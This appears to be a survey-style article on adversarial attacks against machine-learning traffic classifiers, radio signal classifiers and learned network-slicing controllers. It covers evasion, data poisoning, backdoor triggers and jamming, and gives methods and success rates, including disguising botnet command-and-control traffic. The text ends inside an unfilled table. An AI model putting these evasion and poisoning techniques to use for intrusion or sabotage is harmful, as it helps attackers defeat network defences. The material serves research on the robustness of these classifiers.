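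Jin and Apostolaki tested two attackers. The end-host attacker controls the sender or the receiver and can delay packets, insert up to 20 dummy packets and append meaningless bytes to up to 20% of the existing packets. The in-path attacker, such as a compromised router, can only delay packets. Both can alter traffic in only one direction and lengthen the flow by at most 20%. Jin and Apostolaki assumed that any flow within these limits still serves its purpose, but did not run the applications to check.

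Jin and Apostolaki trained four classifiers for each of three tasks: detecting VPN connections (encrypted tunnels), identifying which of 18 mobile apps produced a flow, and estimating the resolution of a video call. The multilayer perceptron and random forest took flow statistics as input, while the transformer and convolutional network took the packet sequence. Accuracy on unaltered traffic ranged from 77% to 94%.

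*PANTS* compares its attack with two earlier ones: the reinforcement-learning method of *Amoeba* (2023) and the blind perturbations of Nasr and colleagues, which work only on the transformer and the convolutional network.

Attack success rate here is the number of altered flows that stay within the limits and fool the classifier, divided by the number of original flows. The median over all combinations of task, model and attacker was 35.31% for PANTS, 19.57% for Amoeba and 10.31% for blind perturbations, although the last figure covers only half the combinations. The paper also reports that PANTS is 70% more likely than Amoeba to find an adversarial flow, and twice as likely as blind perturbations. Dividing the medians would make PANTS 80% more likely than Amoeba and 3.4 times as likely as blind perturbations, so the paper's lower figures probably come from comparing the methods case by case.

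The results behind these medians vary widely. When the end-host attacker targeted the transformer that identified mobile apps, PANTS succeeded for at least 99.75% of flows in every run, Amoeba for 76% to 93%, and blind perturbations for 44% to 54%. PANTS was 51% more likely than Amoeba to succeed for the end-host attacker, and twice as likely for the in-path attacker, which had fewer options.

PANTS has full access to the model and Amoeba has none, so the comparison does not show which would work better for a real attacker. For an operator, the higher rate is the more useful estimate of how weak a classifier is. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. In the end-host test on mobile apps, over half the flows that PANTS altered to fool one model also fooled a second, for most pairs of models.

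Jin and Apostolaki then added PANTS's samples to the training data, retrained the classifiers and repeated the process. They report that this made the classifiers 52.7% more robust, which is the average of 57.65% against PANTS, 49.98% against Amoeba and 50.52% against blind perturbations. The paper gives no formula, but the percentages most likely express the relative fall in attack success. If so, an attack that had succeeded for 60% of flows would succeed for about 28% after retraining.

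Retraining on Amoeba's samples gave an average of only 21.8%. Adding non-adversarial artificial traffic hardly helped, so the improvement did not come from more data alone. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed nearly the same in most cases, although the lowest accuracy for VPN detection fell from 89.0% to 86.0%.

The protection extended to some attackers not included in the training. One perceptron became 72% more robust against an attacker who had twice the allowances and could also split packets.

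### NetGuise: disguising the first 30 packets

PANTS starts from a complete recorded flow, but many classifiers classify a connection after its first few packets, because a busy network cannot store a long history for every connection. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) attacked four such classifiers, which used at most the first 30 packets.

NetGuise assumes a tunnel between a program on the user's computer and a cooperating relay beyond the classifier. Each end may pad or delay the packets it sends, but may not shrink, split, remove or reorder them, or insert new ones. Padding may add at most 30% to the bytes, and delays may add at most 50% to the duration. Unlike NetMasquerade, which learns from probes, NetGuise gets no feedback from its target and trains on a surrogate model.

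Its goal is also stricter than PANTS's. The altered traffic must pass as one particular application that the network allows. NetGuise first takes a sample of real traffic from that application and selects the example that the source traffic can most easily imitate. The score is

$$S=0.3\,C_s+0.3\,C_\tau+0.4\,C_d,$$

where $C_s$, $C_\tau$ and $C_d$ measure how compatible the two are in packet size, timing and direction. Direction has the largest weight because nothing can change it. A transformer then compares the source with the chosen example and outputs two numbers for each packet $t$, $o^s_t$ for padding and $o^\tau_t$ for delay. The last step turns them into permitted changes:

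$$\Delta s_t=\sigma(o^s_t)\,\min\{M-s_t,\;B_s\},\qquad \Delta\tau_t=\sigma(o^\tau_t)\,B_\tau.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $s_t$ is the packet's size, $M$ is the largest packet size the network carries, and $B_s$ and $B_\tau$ are what remains of the two allowances. For example, a packet might be 600 bytes when the maximum is 1,500 and 500 bytes of padding remain. If $\sigma(o^s_t)$ is 0.4, NetGuise adds 200 bytes and has 300 left for later packets.

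NetGuise made internet calls look like streaming 85.1% of the time and like chat 78.5% of the time. Streaming packets are large, so padding can make a call look like streaming, while making it look like chat depends mainly on delays. Both rates are for the case where NetGuise has all 30 packets before it alters the first.

### Why the later packets matter

Wu and colleagues also ran NetGuise packet by packet, so it had to determine how to alter each packet before the next one appeared. The table gives the percentage of altered connections that the classifier labelled as the chosen application.

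| Method | VPN traffic, whole window | VPN traffic, packet by packet | Mobile traffic, whole window | Mobile traffic, packet by packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.0 | 33.2 | 81.8 | 5.6 |
| Amoeba | 61.7 | 13.9 | 64.0 | 1.6 |
| Blind perturbations | 18.5 | 15.5 | 22.2 | 4.1 |

The whole-window figures are averages over four classifiers that decide after 30 packets, while the other figures average decisions after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets. This difference does not explain the fall on VPN traffic, where NetGuise's best result at any single decision point was 37.9%.

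One reason for the fall is that NetGuise can only add to traffic. If it pads a small packet and then receives a large one that would have suited the target application anyway, it cannot remove the padding. It must also divide a limited allowance among packets it has not yet received, and it cannot predict which example of the target application the rest of the connection will resemble.

Its changes to VPN traffic fit this explanation. Packet by packet, it added nearly as much delay as it was allowed (49.9%, with a limit of 50%) but only a tenth of the padding (3.0%, with a limit of 30%). Amoeba succeeded 40% of the time when the classifier decided after five packets and 2.9% when it decided after ten, perhaps because Amoeba's early changes no longer suited the longer sequence.

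A real sender could not wait for all 30 packets, because many of the later ones are replies to earlier ones. If the tunnel held back the first packet, the rest would never arrive. The 82% is therefore an upper limit, and Wu and colleagues present it as one.

Missing information about later packets explains at most part of the drop on mobile traffic. Blind perturbations never use later packets, yet their success rate fell from 22.2% to 4.1% on mobile traffic, while it fell only slightly on VPN traffic. Some other difference between the two tests must therefore have contributed. NetGuise still caused 41.9% of mobile connections to be misclassified, but it had little control over which class they were assigned to. About 13% of the misclassified connections were assigned to the chosen class, compared with the 9% expected if they were spread evenly over the other 11 applications. On VPN traffic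 the share was 59%, compared with 25% for an even spread.

To check that the altered packets would survive a real network stack, Wu and colleagues replayed 200 connections on a software test network. The disguise still worked for 80.1% of them, but the researchers had prepared these connections with the whole window available.

### Retraining, longer windows and fewer features

In a further test on VPN traffic, the classifier's owner and the sender took turns adapting. Each round, the owner trained a new classifier on the original data plus an equal number of the latest disguised connections with their true labels, and the sender then trained a new version of NetGuise. Targeted evasion fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first round, then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. The strongest rival method ended at 17.8%. The owner discarded older disguised connections each round, and an owner who kept them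 might have done better. NetGuise had the whole window throughout, so 43.5% is also an upper limit.

Changing the classifier's input had a greater effect. The F1 score in the table is for unaltered traffic.

| Classifier's input | F1 score, % | Targeted evasion, % |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2 | 82.4 |
| First 50 packets | 98.8 | 43.6 |
| First 100 packets | 97.7 | 26.1 |
| Directions and delays only | 62.1 | 42.3 |
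| Directions only | 41.5 | 2.7 |

A classifier that uses only packet directions is nearly immune to NetGuise, which cannot alter them, but it is too inaccurate to run a network. Longer windows preserve accuracy but require more time and memory. In this test, however, NetGuise did not change any packet after the thirtieth. A sender who knew about the longer window could keep padding and delaying packets, which would probably reduce the window's benefit.

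Another possible defence is to flag encrypted connections whose traffic pattern resembles video streaming but whose opening messages match a different program. This could work because NetGuise does not alter the opening messages, and their structure can reveal which program sent them. Wu and colleagues point out this weakness but did not test a classifier that exploits it.

### Who the "attacker" may be

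Wu and colleagues designed their tests around censorship. The classifier belongs to a censor who blocks some applications and allows others, and the "attacker" is a person trying to make a call or use a proxy. Amoeba is also meant to evade censorship. An "adversary" in this sense is whoever wants the classifier to be wrong, and Nasr and colleagues note that theirs need not be malicious. It may be a Tor relay that alters traffic to protect its users from a hostile internet provider.

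The same technique can serve any of these purposes. One of the traffic types that NetGuise disguised as streaming, with 85.8% success when it had the whole window, was command-and-control traffic, which botnet operators exchange with infected computers. Wu and colleagues chose it because it resembles the tunnels and proxies that censors block. A company that retrains its classifier to find botnets and a state that retrains one to find proxies would therefore use much the same methods.

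### Poisoning the training data

All these attacks target a classifier that has already been trained. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a backdoor attack carried out during training, in which the model learns to associate a chosen pattern, the trigger, with the label the attacker wants. The attacker can add traffic to the network that supplies the training data but cannot change labels, remove traffic or interfere with the training itself.

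The targeted classifiers used summaries of connection logs. Each data point covers one computer's connections over 30 seconds, with features such as the number of connections and the total, smallest and largest byte counts. An attacker can change these features by opening extra connections.

To make a trigger that turns a "malicious" label into "benign", the attacker first finds the eight features that matter most to the classification. A decision tree trained on the attacker's own data can rank them. For each feature, the attacker picks a high value, at the 95th percentile of malicious traffic, because adding connections can raise a count but never lower it. The attacker then finds the recorded malicious data point closest to these values and uses the run of consecutive connections that produced it as the trigger. The attacker repeats the trigger amid traffic that the defender will label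 benign and, once the classifier is trained, repeats it alongside malicious traffic.

Severi and colleagues tested this on recordings of a botnet called Neris. They measured success as the share of malicious test points that the poisoned model labelled benign once they carried the trigger, counting only points that an unpoisoned model had classified correctly. Against gradient-boosted decision trees, altering 0.1% of the training points gave success rates of up to 70%, and altering 1% gave 95%. A neural network was harder to poison, and the same kind of trigger succeeded about 70% of the time at the higher poisoning rates. On ordinary traffic, the F1 score changed by less than 0.04 on average, so routine accuracy tests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

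The same method could make video traffic pass as chat or file transfer, for instance to get around a company's ban on video. It was much less effective when the classifier learned its own features from blocks of 100 connections. In that case, the trigger had to fill half the block, and the success rate was 6.6% with 1% of the data altered and 63.4% with 10% altered.

An anomaly detector trained on clean data found hardly any of the poisoned points. Severi and colleagues also generated triggers with a statistical model of normal traffic, which made them smaller and harder to notice. They acknowledge that some of these connections might violate TCP's rules. Triggers copied from recorded traffic avoid most of that risk.

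The attack also requires the attacker's extra connections to end up in training examples marked benign. A defender who trains only on traffic from computers known to be clean would exclude those connections.

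## Radio signal classifiers attacked over the air

Altering packets requires a computer or router on their path, but an attacker can alter what a radio receiver picks up with just a nearby transmitter, because the antenna adds together all the signals on its frequency. Researchers have used this to attack neural networks that recognise a signal's modulation, identify the device that sent it or decode its message.

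### From radio waves to numbers

A radio wave carries bits through changes in its strength, phase or frequency, and a modulation scheme assigns bits to these changes. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches between two opposite phases, so each symbol, the basic unit of the signal, carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases and carries two bits per symbol. QAM16 uses 16 combinations of strength and phase and carries four bits per symbol. Schemes that carry more bits per symbol send data faster, but noise causes more errors because their symbols are more alike.

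A receiver measures the wave several times per symbol. Each sample has an in-phase component $I$ and a quadrature component $Q$, which engineers write as one complex number, $I+jQ$. That number's magnitude gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the phase. A neural classifier takes a run of these samples and outputs the most likely modulation.

A receiver normally knows the modulation of signals meant for it, so classifiers are useful mainly for other people's signals. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) gives the example of dynamic spectrum access, in which devices adapt their transmissions to whoever else is using a frequency. An attacker who made a signal look like a licensed user's could keep other devices off that frequency. Regulators can use the same classifiers to look for illegal transmitters,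 and eavesdroppers can use them as a first step towards decoding what they intercept.

Much of the research attacks one convolutional network, VT-CNN2, using one public dataset, RML2016.10a. The dataset holds 220,000 synthetic signals in 11 modulations, from signals almost buried in noise to very clear ones. Each signal has 128 samples, or 256 numbers, which cover only 16 symbols.

### Signal, perturbation and noise

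Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, model what reaches the classifier as the sum of three parts. For sample $i$,

$$r_i=h^{t}_i\,x_i+h^{a}_i\,\delta_i+n_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the wanted signal, $\delta_i$ the attacker's perturbation and $n_i$ the noise. The complex numbers $h^t_i$ and $h^a_i$ describe the channels, the paths that the two signals take to the receiver. The magnitude of $h$ is the factor by which the path weakens a signal, and its angle is the phase shift that the path adds. The attacker and the transmitter stand in different places, so their channels differ.

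Engineers compare powers in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 dB, a ratio of 2 is about 3 dB, and a ratio of 1/100 is −20 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, relate the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by

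$$\mathrm{PNR}=\mathrm{PSR}+\mathrm{SNR}\quad\text{(in dB)}.$$

If the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the perturbation is as strong as the noise, the PNR is 0 dB and the PSR is −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power.

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation quasi-imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. This threshold is lenient, because a perturbation as strong as the noise doubles the unwanted power at the receiver. A receiver that tracks its noise level could detect the 3 dB rise, although its operator might attribute it to ordinary interference.

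### The first attack on a modulation classifier

Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box attack looks for the weakest perturbation that changes the label. For each modulation $c$, it computes the direction that most quickly makes the signal look like $c$:

$$g_c=\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x,c)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,c)\|_2}.$$

It then uses bisection to find how far the signal has to move in the direction $-g_c$ before the classifier errs. It tests the middle of the permitted range, keeps the half that contains this threshold and repeats. Finally, it picks the modulation that needed the shortest move.

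VT-CNN2's accuracy fell to zero at all three tested signal-to-noise ratios once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still lowered accuracy significantly.

The attacker must know each signal in advance to use this attack. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also computed a universal perturbation. They stacked the normalised gradients of a set of sample signals in a matrix and found its first principal component, the direction along which the gradients vary most. The perturbation is this direction scaled to the permitted power. With 50 signals, the calculation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 31 seconds for the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the resulting perturbation fooled the classifier more often. At a tenth of the signal's power, it cut the classifier's accuracy by half.

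They then computed the perturbation on a surrogate model with a different architecture and shifted it in time by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the start. This perturbation worked nearly as well as the white-box version. The attacker would therefore not need access to the model or need to know exactly when the receiver starts each run of samples.

All these perturbations were far more damaging than random noise of the same power, which is what a conventional jammer transmits. Noise spreads its power over all 256 numbers in the input, so on average only 1/256 of it falls along any one direction. Flowers and colleagues found that a fast gradient sign method perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power made VT-CNN2 less accurate than random guessing. Noise needed 8 dB more, about six times the power, to do the same damage.

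This difference lets an attacker transmit from farther away. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a saving of 8 dB lets the same transmitter work from about 2.5 times as far. A weak perturbation is also harder to trace, and it may leave the communication intact, so that nobody notices a fault. A jammer strong enough to ruin the classifier would probably disturb the link as well.

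Longer inputs improve a classifier's accuracy but also make it easier to attack. Flowers and colleagues trained three versions of a network on 128, 256 and 512 samples per signal. The 512-sample version was the most accurate on clean signals, but once the perturbation exceeded about 3% of the signal's power, it became the least accurate and the 128-sample version became the most accurate.

### What the channel does to a perturbation

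Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation directly to the samples in the dataset, which amounts to setting $h^a_i=1$. Kim and colleagues call this the best case for the attacker. A real channel weakens the perturbation and shifts its phase, and the phase shift may matter more. If the perturbation arrives at half its amplitude and 60 degrees out of phase, only $0.5\times\cos 60^\circ$, or a quarter of the original amplitude, acts in the intended direction. At 90 degrees, none of it does, and at 180 degrees it pushes the classifier towards the right answer. If every sample gets its own random phase, the effects cancel on average and the perturbation acts much like noise.

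To make up for this, an attacker can choose a perturbation that has the right form when it arrives. For a targeted attack on modulation $c$, Kim and colleagues require

$$h^{a}_i\,\delta_i=-\alpha\,\big[\nabla_x L(\theta,r,c)\big]_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Solving for $\delta_i$ means dividing by $h^a_i$, which is expensive where the channel is poor. If a path reduces the amplitude to a tenth, the attacker has to send that sample with 100 times the power.

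In simulations, perturbations that ignored the channel failed to fool VT-CNN2 within the power limit, while those designed for the channel lowered its accuracy significantly. A perturbation made for one receiver did not work on another with a different channel, so an attacker who wanted to fool several receivers with one transmission had to design the perturbation for all their channels together.

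It is difficult for an attacker to know the channel to a receiver that only listens, because the receiver sends no signal to measure. The white-box attack also requires knowing the signal at the receiver and transmitting in perfect synchrony with it. Kim and colleagues relaxed these requirements in turn. They considered attackers who know only how the channel generally varies, and used a universal perturbation for attackers who know neither the signal nor the model. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, add that an attacker cannot query a radio classifier like an online image service. The attacker has to infer the classifier's decisions from how the other radios behave, and collects training data for a surrogate model through another imperfect channel.

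Noise can also undo an attack, but it is an unreliable defence. Flowers and colleagues took one BPSK signal that a perturbation had disguised and added random noise to it a thousand times at each noise level. When the noise reached half the perturbation's power, the classifier was right again on average. In the same test on a QPSK signal, noise made the output more erratic without restoring the right answer, and the 8PSK and QAM16 signals showed no such effect. Kim and colleagues had more success training the classifier on noisy copies of its data, and they used randomised smoothing, the technique behind BARS, to certify some of its answers.

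### Hiding a signal from an eavesdropper

A transmitter can also perturb its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misclassifies it. This removes the timing problem, since the signal and perturbation leave the same antenna together. However, the perturbation also reaches the intended receiver and can make the message harder to decode.

The partner has an easier task than the eavesdropper because it already knows the modulation and is synchronised with the transmitter. It can therefore filter each symbol's samples and keep a single value. With BPSK, only the sign of that value matters, so the perturbation causes an error only if it helps push the value across zero. The eavesdropper's classifier responds to the shape of the whole waveform, which is easier to disturb.

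Flowers and colleagues simulated this trade-off, assuming full knowledge of the eavesdropper's model. For BPSK at signal-to-noise ratios above 15 dB, a perturbation with 40% of the signal's power cut the classifier's accuracy to about zero without a noticeable rise in bit errors. At 10 dB, with a perturbation at 16% of the signal's power, the transmitter needed about 2 dB (nearly 60%) more power to keep the partner's error rate unchanged. With QPSK, it needed 4 dB more, or 2.5 times the power, to bring the classifier below 20% accuracy at an unchanged error rate. Error-correcting codes, which the simulation did not include, might reduce the extra power needed.

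An eavesdropper normally filters out frequencies outside the signal's band before classifying it. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, found that this filtering removes much of the effect of perturbations meant to disguise the signal. They used a dataset with 26 modulations and perturbations at 1% of the signal's power. The table shows the percentage of correctly recognised signals whose label changed.

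| Method | Without filter | After filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 91.88 | 41.08 |
| Projected gradient descent | 97.65 | 44.62 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.01 | 45.26 |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.55 | 44.07 |
| Wen and colleagues | 92.84 | 90.17 |

The filter reduced the first four perturbations' power relative to the signal by only about 30%, but they succeeded half as often. Much of their effect must have depended on the high frequencies that the filter removed. Wen and colleagues passed the gradient through a copy of the filter at each step, which kept the perturbation inside the signal's band. They also restricted the perturbation to the parts of the signal that the classifier relied on most. This perturbation still succeeded at least 87.9% of the time with four types of filter and three bandwidths.

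They report no bit-error rate for the partner, although the partner's filter cannot remove a perturbation inside the band. When the signal is 18 dB above the noise, a perturbation 20 dB below the signal has a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −2 dB, so it is weaker than the noise. It would probably do little harm to BPSK but more to the densest schemes in the dataset, such as QAM256. They leave fading channels and unknown classifiers to future work.

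### Device fingerprints

Small manufacturing differences in oscillators and amplifiers distort each radio's signal in a characteristic way. A neural network can learn to identify devices by these distortions, which offers a way to authenticate sensors that lack the power for heavy cryptography.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such a system with real hardware. They recorded ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power, long-range radio technology, from two metres away in an office. Three types of neural network, trained on 36,000 packets per device, identified the sender with more than 92% accuracy on several days. The signals were real, unlike those in the simulations by Flowers and Kim, but Ma and colleagues added the perturbations on a computer afterwards. An over-the-air test would have required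 a second radio to send the perturbation while the receiver was working, and the second radio's hardware errors and an unknown channel would have affected the signal.

The networks receive a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time, from which earlier processing has removed the influence of the channel. Ma and colleagues altered this spectrogram directly rather than the radio samples, which makes theirs a feature-space attack. Their power ratios compare values in the spectrogram and do not translate directly into the transmit power an attacker would need.

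An attacker with full knowledge of the convolutional network used projected gradient descent to cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −30 dB. Making packets appear to come from one chosen device was harder. The network assigned 21.3% of packets to that device at −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB, where the perturbation is almost a third as strong as the signal. The 21.3% figure overstates the attack's success because the measure also counts packets that the chosen device really sent, presumably about a tenth of the total.

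A universal perturbation, which is more practical against live packets, levelled off at a 90% success rate. At high power, it made the network assign every packet to the same device, so the network was still right about the tenth of packets that device had sent. Perturbations transferred almost perfectly between two related types of recurrent network, while the worst pairing of surrogate and target reached 49.4%.

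Ma and colleagues also simulated the delay in a live attack. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical preambles of about one millisecond each, which the fingerprinting system examines. The attacker would need the first two preambles to synchronise and up to another millisecond to respond, so the perturbation could cover only 63% to 75% of the eight. This synchronised perturbation was less effective than a complete one but more effective than one sent without regard to timing, and extra power made up much of the loss.

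In the most demanding test, the attacker had trained a different type of neural network on ten other devices and faced the same delay. The perturbation still made the classifier misidentify 81.7% of packets at −18 dB, compared with about 0.4% for random noise, though the paper's conclusion gives the first figure as 80.5%. Ma and colleagues did not test a defence.

### Learned transceivers

Some researchers propose replacing the separate steps of a radio link, such as modulation and error correction, with a wireless autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. An encoder turns a message into a signal, and a decoder turns the received signal back into the message. An attack that fools the autoencoder makes it output the wrong message, whereas fooling a signal classifier only produces a wrong label.

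Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, simulated an attack on a transmitter that sends four-bit messages to four receivers, each message spread over 16 symbols. Four attackers with 16 antennas each aim a perturbation at one receiver apiece. Some of each beam leaks to the other receivers, and the combined leakage could give the attackers away. They therefore choose their powers $P$ to maximise the product, over all receivers, of

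$$\gamma_a=\frac{P_a\,e_a}{\sum_{j\neq a}P_j\,r_j+\sigma^2},$$

where $e_a$ is the strength of attacker $a$'s path to its own target, $r_j$ the strength with which attacker $j$ leaks to that target and $\sigma^2$ the noise power. Solving this afresh whenever a receiver moves takes too long, so Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 solved cases to predict the powers from the receivers' positions. A generative adversarial network then designs the perturbations. Its generator receives the current state of the attack channel, so it can adapt as the channel changes.

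An attack counted as successful only if the receiver decoded the wrong message and the attacker stayed within its power limit. By this measure, the method beat five others for every attacker, and its success varied least as channels changed. The simulation assumes that the attackers are synchronised with the transmitter and share a controller that has every receiver's position.

The paper describes the attacks as undetectable because they keep the waveform closer to the clean one than rival methods do. But a receiver under attack never gets the clean waveform, so it could not make this comparison. The distance between the waveforms does not establish whether a detector would notice the perturbation.

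### Radio backdoors

Severi and colleagues hid a backdoor in a traffic classifier by adding connections to the network that supplied its training data. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) used the transmitter's power amplifier to hide one in a modulation classifier. An amplifier clips any part of a signal above a certain amplitude. The attacker raises samples just below this limit so that the amplifier distorts them, and labels the altered signals as a chosen modulation. The trained network then associates the distortion with that modulation.

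In a simulation with 11 modulations, altering 5% of the training signals was enough to make the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to about 95% of triggered signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB. Two earlier backdoors, which alter the dataset after reception, needed 12% and 15%. Accuracy on ordinary signals stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's.

Three defences failed to find the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that turns any input into a given class, and flags any class for which that change is unusually small. It treats an anomaly index above 2 as suspicious, but every modulation scored between 0.92 and 1.13. STRIP disturbs an input repeatedly and checks whether the classification stays unusually constant, but the results were almost the same for clean and triggered signals. Activation clustering looks for separate groups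 in the network's internal responses, but it found no clear separation.

The attack is less physical than its name suggests. Salmi and Bogucka argue that attackers can rarely access a stored dataset, yet the attacker they model changes the labels, which someone who controls only a transmitter may be unable to do. To activate the backdoor, a second transmitter sends an estimate of the distortion alongside a legitimate signal. The simulation adds this estimate directly to the received signal, without modeling the channel between the second transmitter and the receiver. Salmi and Bogucka cite earlier work in which fading did not affect a different trigger, but Kim and colleagues' results are a reason to test this again.

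In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), the same researchers use SHAP, a method for explaining a model's output, to choose the trigger's position. They replace stretches of the signal in random combinations, measure how much each stretch contributes to the score of the chosen modulation, and put the trigger where the contribution is greatest. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB, the attack succeeded 80.3% of the time, no better than the stronger of two rival attacks. At −16 dB, it succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% and 41.4% for the rivals.

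The result at −16 dB is hard to interpret. The trigger is at least 15 dB weaker than the signal around it, so its PNR is −31 dB or lower, less than a thousandth of the noise power. The poisoned network may favour the chosen modulation whenever noise hides the signal, with or without the trigger. This would not show up in the accuracy figures, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about as often as one that guesses. The share of untriggered signals that receive the chosen label would show whether this is happening.

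This backdoor also got past the three defences. The figures for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are identical to those for the amplifier attack, even though the triggers and simulated signals differ, so the figures may not be independent measurements.

### Training for unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training protects a modulation classifier best against the attacks used in the training, as it does other models. Radio adds the difficulty that signals in the field differ from those in the training data. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, tried to deal with both through meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. They combined five attack methods with 11 surrogate models and treated each combination as a separate task. For each task, the classifier's parameters $\theta$ first take a few steps on one part of the data:

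$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{support}}(\theta).$$

Training then adjusts the original $\theta$ to reduce the loss of $\theta'$ on the rest of the data. The aim is a starting point that can be adapted to a new attack with a few examples.

They trained the classifier on RML2016.10a and tested it on attacked signals from a newer dataset with more difficult channels, using seven modulations found in both datasets. The table gives the percentage of signals misclassified. For the last column, they also adapted the classifier to the newer dataset using ten labelled signals per modulation and many unlabelled ones.

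| Training | Without adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 77.1 |
| Clean signals | 79.6 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| Meta-learning | 53.6 | 39.1 |

Training on clean signals alone was of little use, given that random guessing among seven modulations would be wrong 85.7% of the time. Meta-learning did clearly better than ordinary adversarial training. With adaptation, it needed five labelled signals per modulation to reach the level that adversarial training reached with 15. The best classifier was still wrong about 40% of the time.

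Owfi and colleagues call the test attacks completely unseen because they left five of the 55 combinations out of training. But each attack method occurs in 11 combinations, so the training data still included every method in the test, if not with the same surrogate or signals.

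## Jamming that misleads learned network slicing

Unlike a modulation classifier, which only labels signals, a learned network-slicing controller decides which users get radio capacity and may keep learning from the results. A jammer can ruin transmissions while it is on. The jamming is also a poisoning attack if the failed transmissions lead the controller to learn a worse policy that persists after the jamming stops.

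### One network, several services

Network slicing divides one physical mobile network into several virtual networks, called slices. Researchers usually consider three kinds. Enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB) carries video and other heavy traffic. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) is for uses such as robot control, where a late message can be as bad as a lost one. Massive machine-type communication (mMTC) connects large numbers of sensors. Each slice has its own service level agreement (SLA), which sets out what the operator guarantees, such as a minimum data rate.

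All slices share the same resource blocks, small portions of radio spectrum that the base station assigns for short periods. A block stays occupied until the request using it ends, so serving an unimportant request now may mean turning away an important one a moment later.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Optimization in 5G Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2020) trained a controller to take this into account. In a simulation of 1,000 time slots, it served requests with a total priority weight of 1,807. The total was 1,456 for a myopic rule that maximised only the weight served in the current slot, 1,416 for serving requests in order of arrival, and 1,334 for choosing at random.

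### What the controller learns

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) attacked this controller in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*. In their simulation, 30 devices together send an average of 1.5 requests per 0.23-millisecond slot, and the base station has 11 resource blocks. Each request has a weight from 1 to 5, a minimum data rate, a duration of up to 10 slots and a deadline of up to 20 slots for service to start.

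The state $s_t$ records which blocks are free, together with the weight and block requirement of the request under consideration. An action $a_t$ assigns blocks to a request. The reward $r_t$ is the request's weight if the transmission succeeds and zero if it fails. The controller keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the table after every action:

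$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\Big(r_t+\gamma\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95.

Suppose that the table gives a value of 23 to assigning a certain block to a request of weight 4, and that the best action in the next state is worth 20. If the transmission succeeds, the new estimate is $4+0.95\times 20=23$, and the value stays the same. If a jammer makes it fail, the reward is 0 and the value becomes

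$$23+0.1\,(0+19-23)=22.6.$$

If assigning a different block has a value of 22.8, the controller now prefers that block. Each later success would close a tenth of the remaining gap, so the first block's value would need seven successes to rise above 22.8 again. But the controller updates only the values of actions it takes, so after switching it gets no new evidence about the first block until it tries that block again.

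A jammed block is useless, so its zero reward is accurate while the jamming lasts. That reward misleads the controller only once the jammer stops or moves to other blocks.

### How the jammer chooses its blocks

The jammer has no access to the controller's table or to the requests' weights. It senses which blocks are free and jams a limited number of them, because its energy budget is too small to jam all 11. A device whose transmission fails sends the base station a short message called a negative acknowledgement. The jammer knows it hit a request when it detects this message, which it doesn't need to decode.

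The jammer learns from this feedback using the same update rule as its victim. Its state is the set of free blocks, its action is the choice of blocks to jam, and its reward is the number of requests that fail. Shi and colleagues call this a surrogate model, although it learns where jamming works rather than reproducing the controller's table.

With a budget of five blocks, the jammer must learn a table of about 32,000 combinations of state and action. The attack lasts 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds, so the jammer can try at most a third of the combinations.

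Shi and colleagues compared this learned attack with random jamming and with a myopic jammer that maximises immediate failures. Before the attack, the controller's average reward was 3.032 per slot. The table shows the largest fall in this average and how many slots it took to return to normal after the jamming stopped.

| Blocks jammed | Fall, learned | Fall, myopic | Fall, random | Recovery, learned | Recovery, myopic | Recovery, random |
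|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
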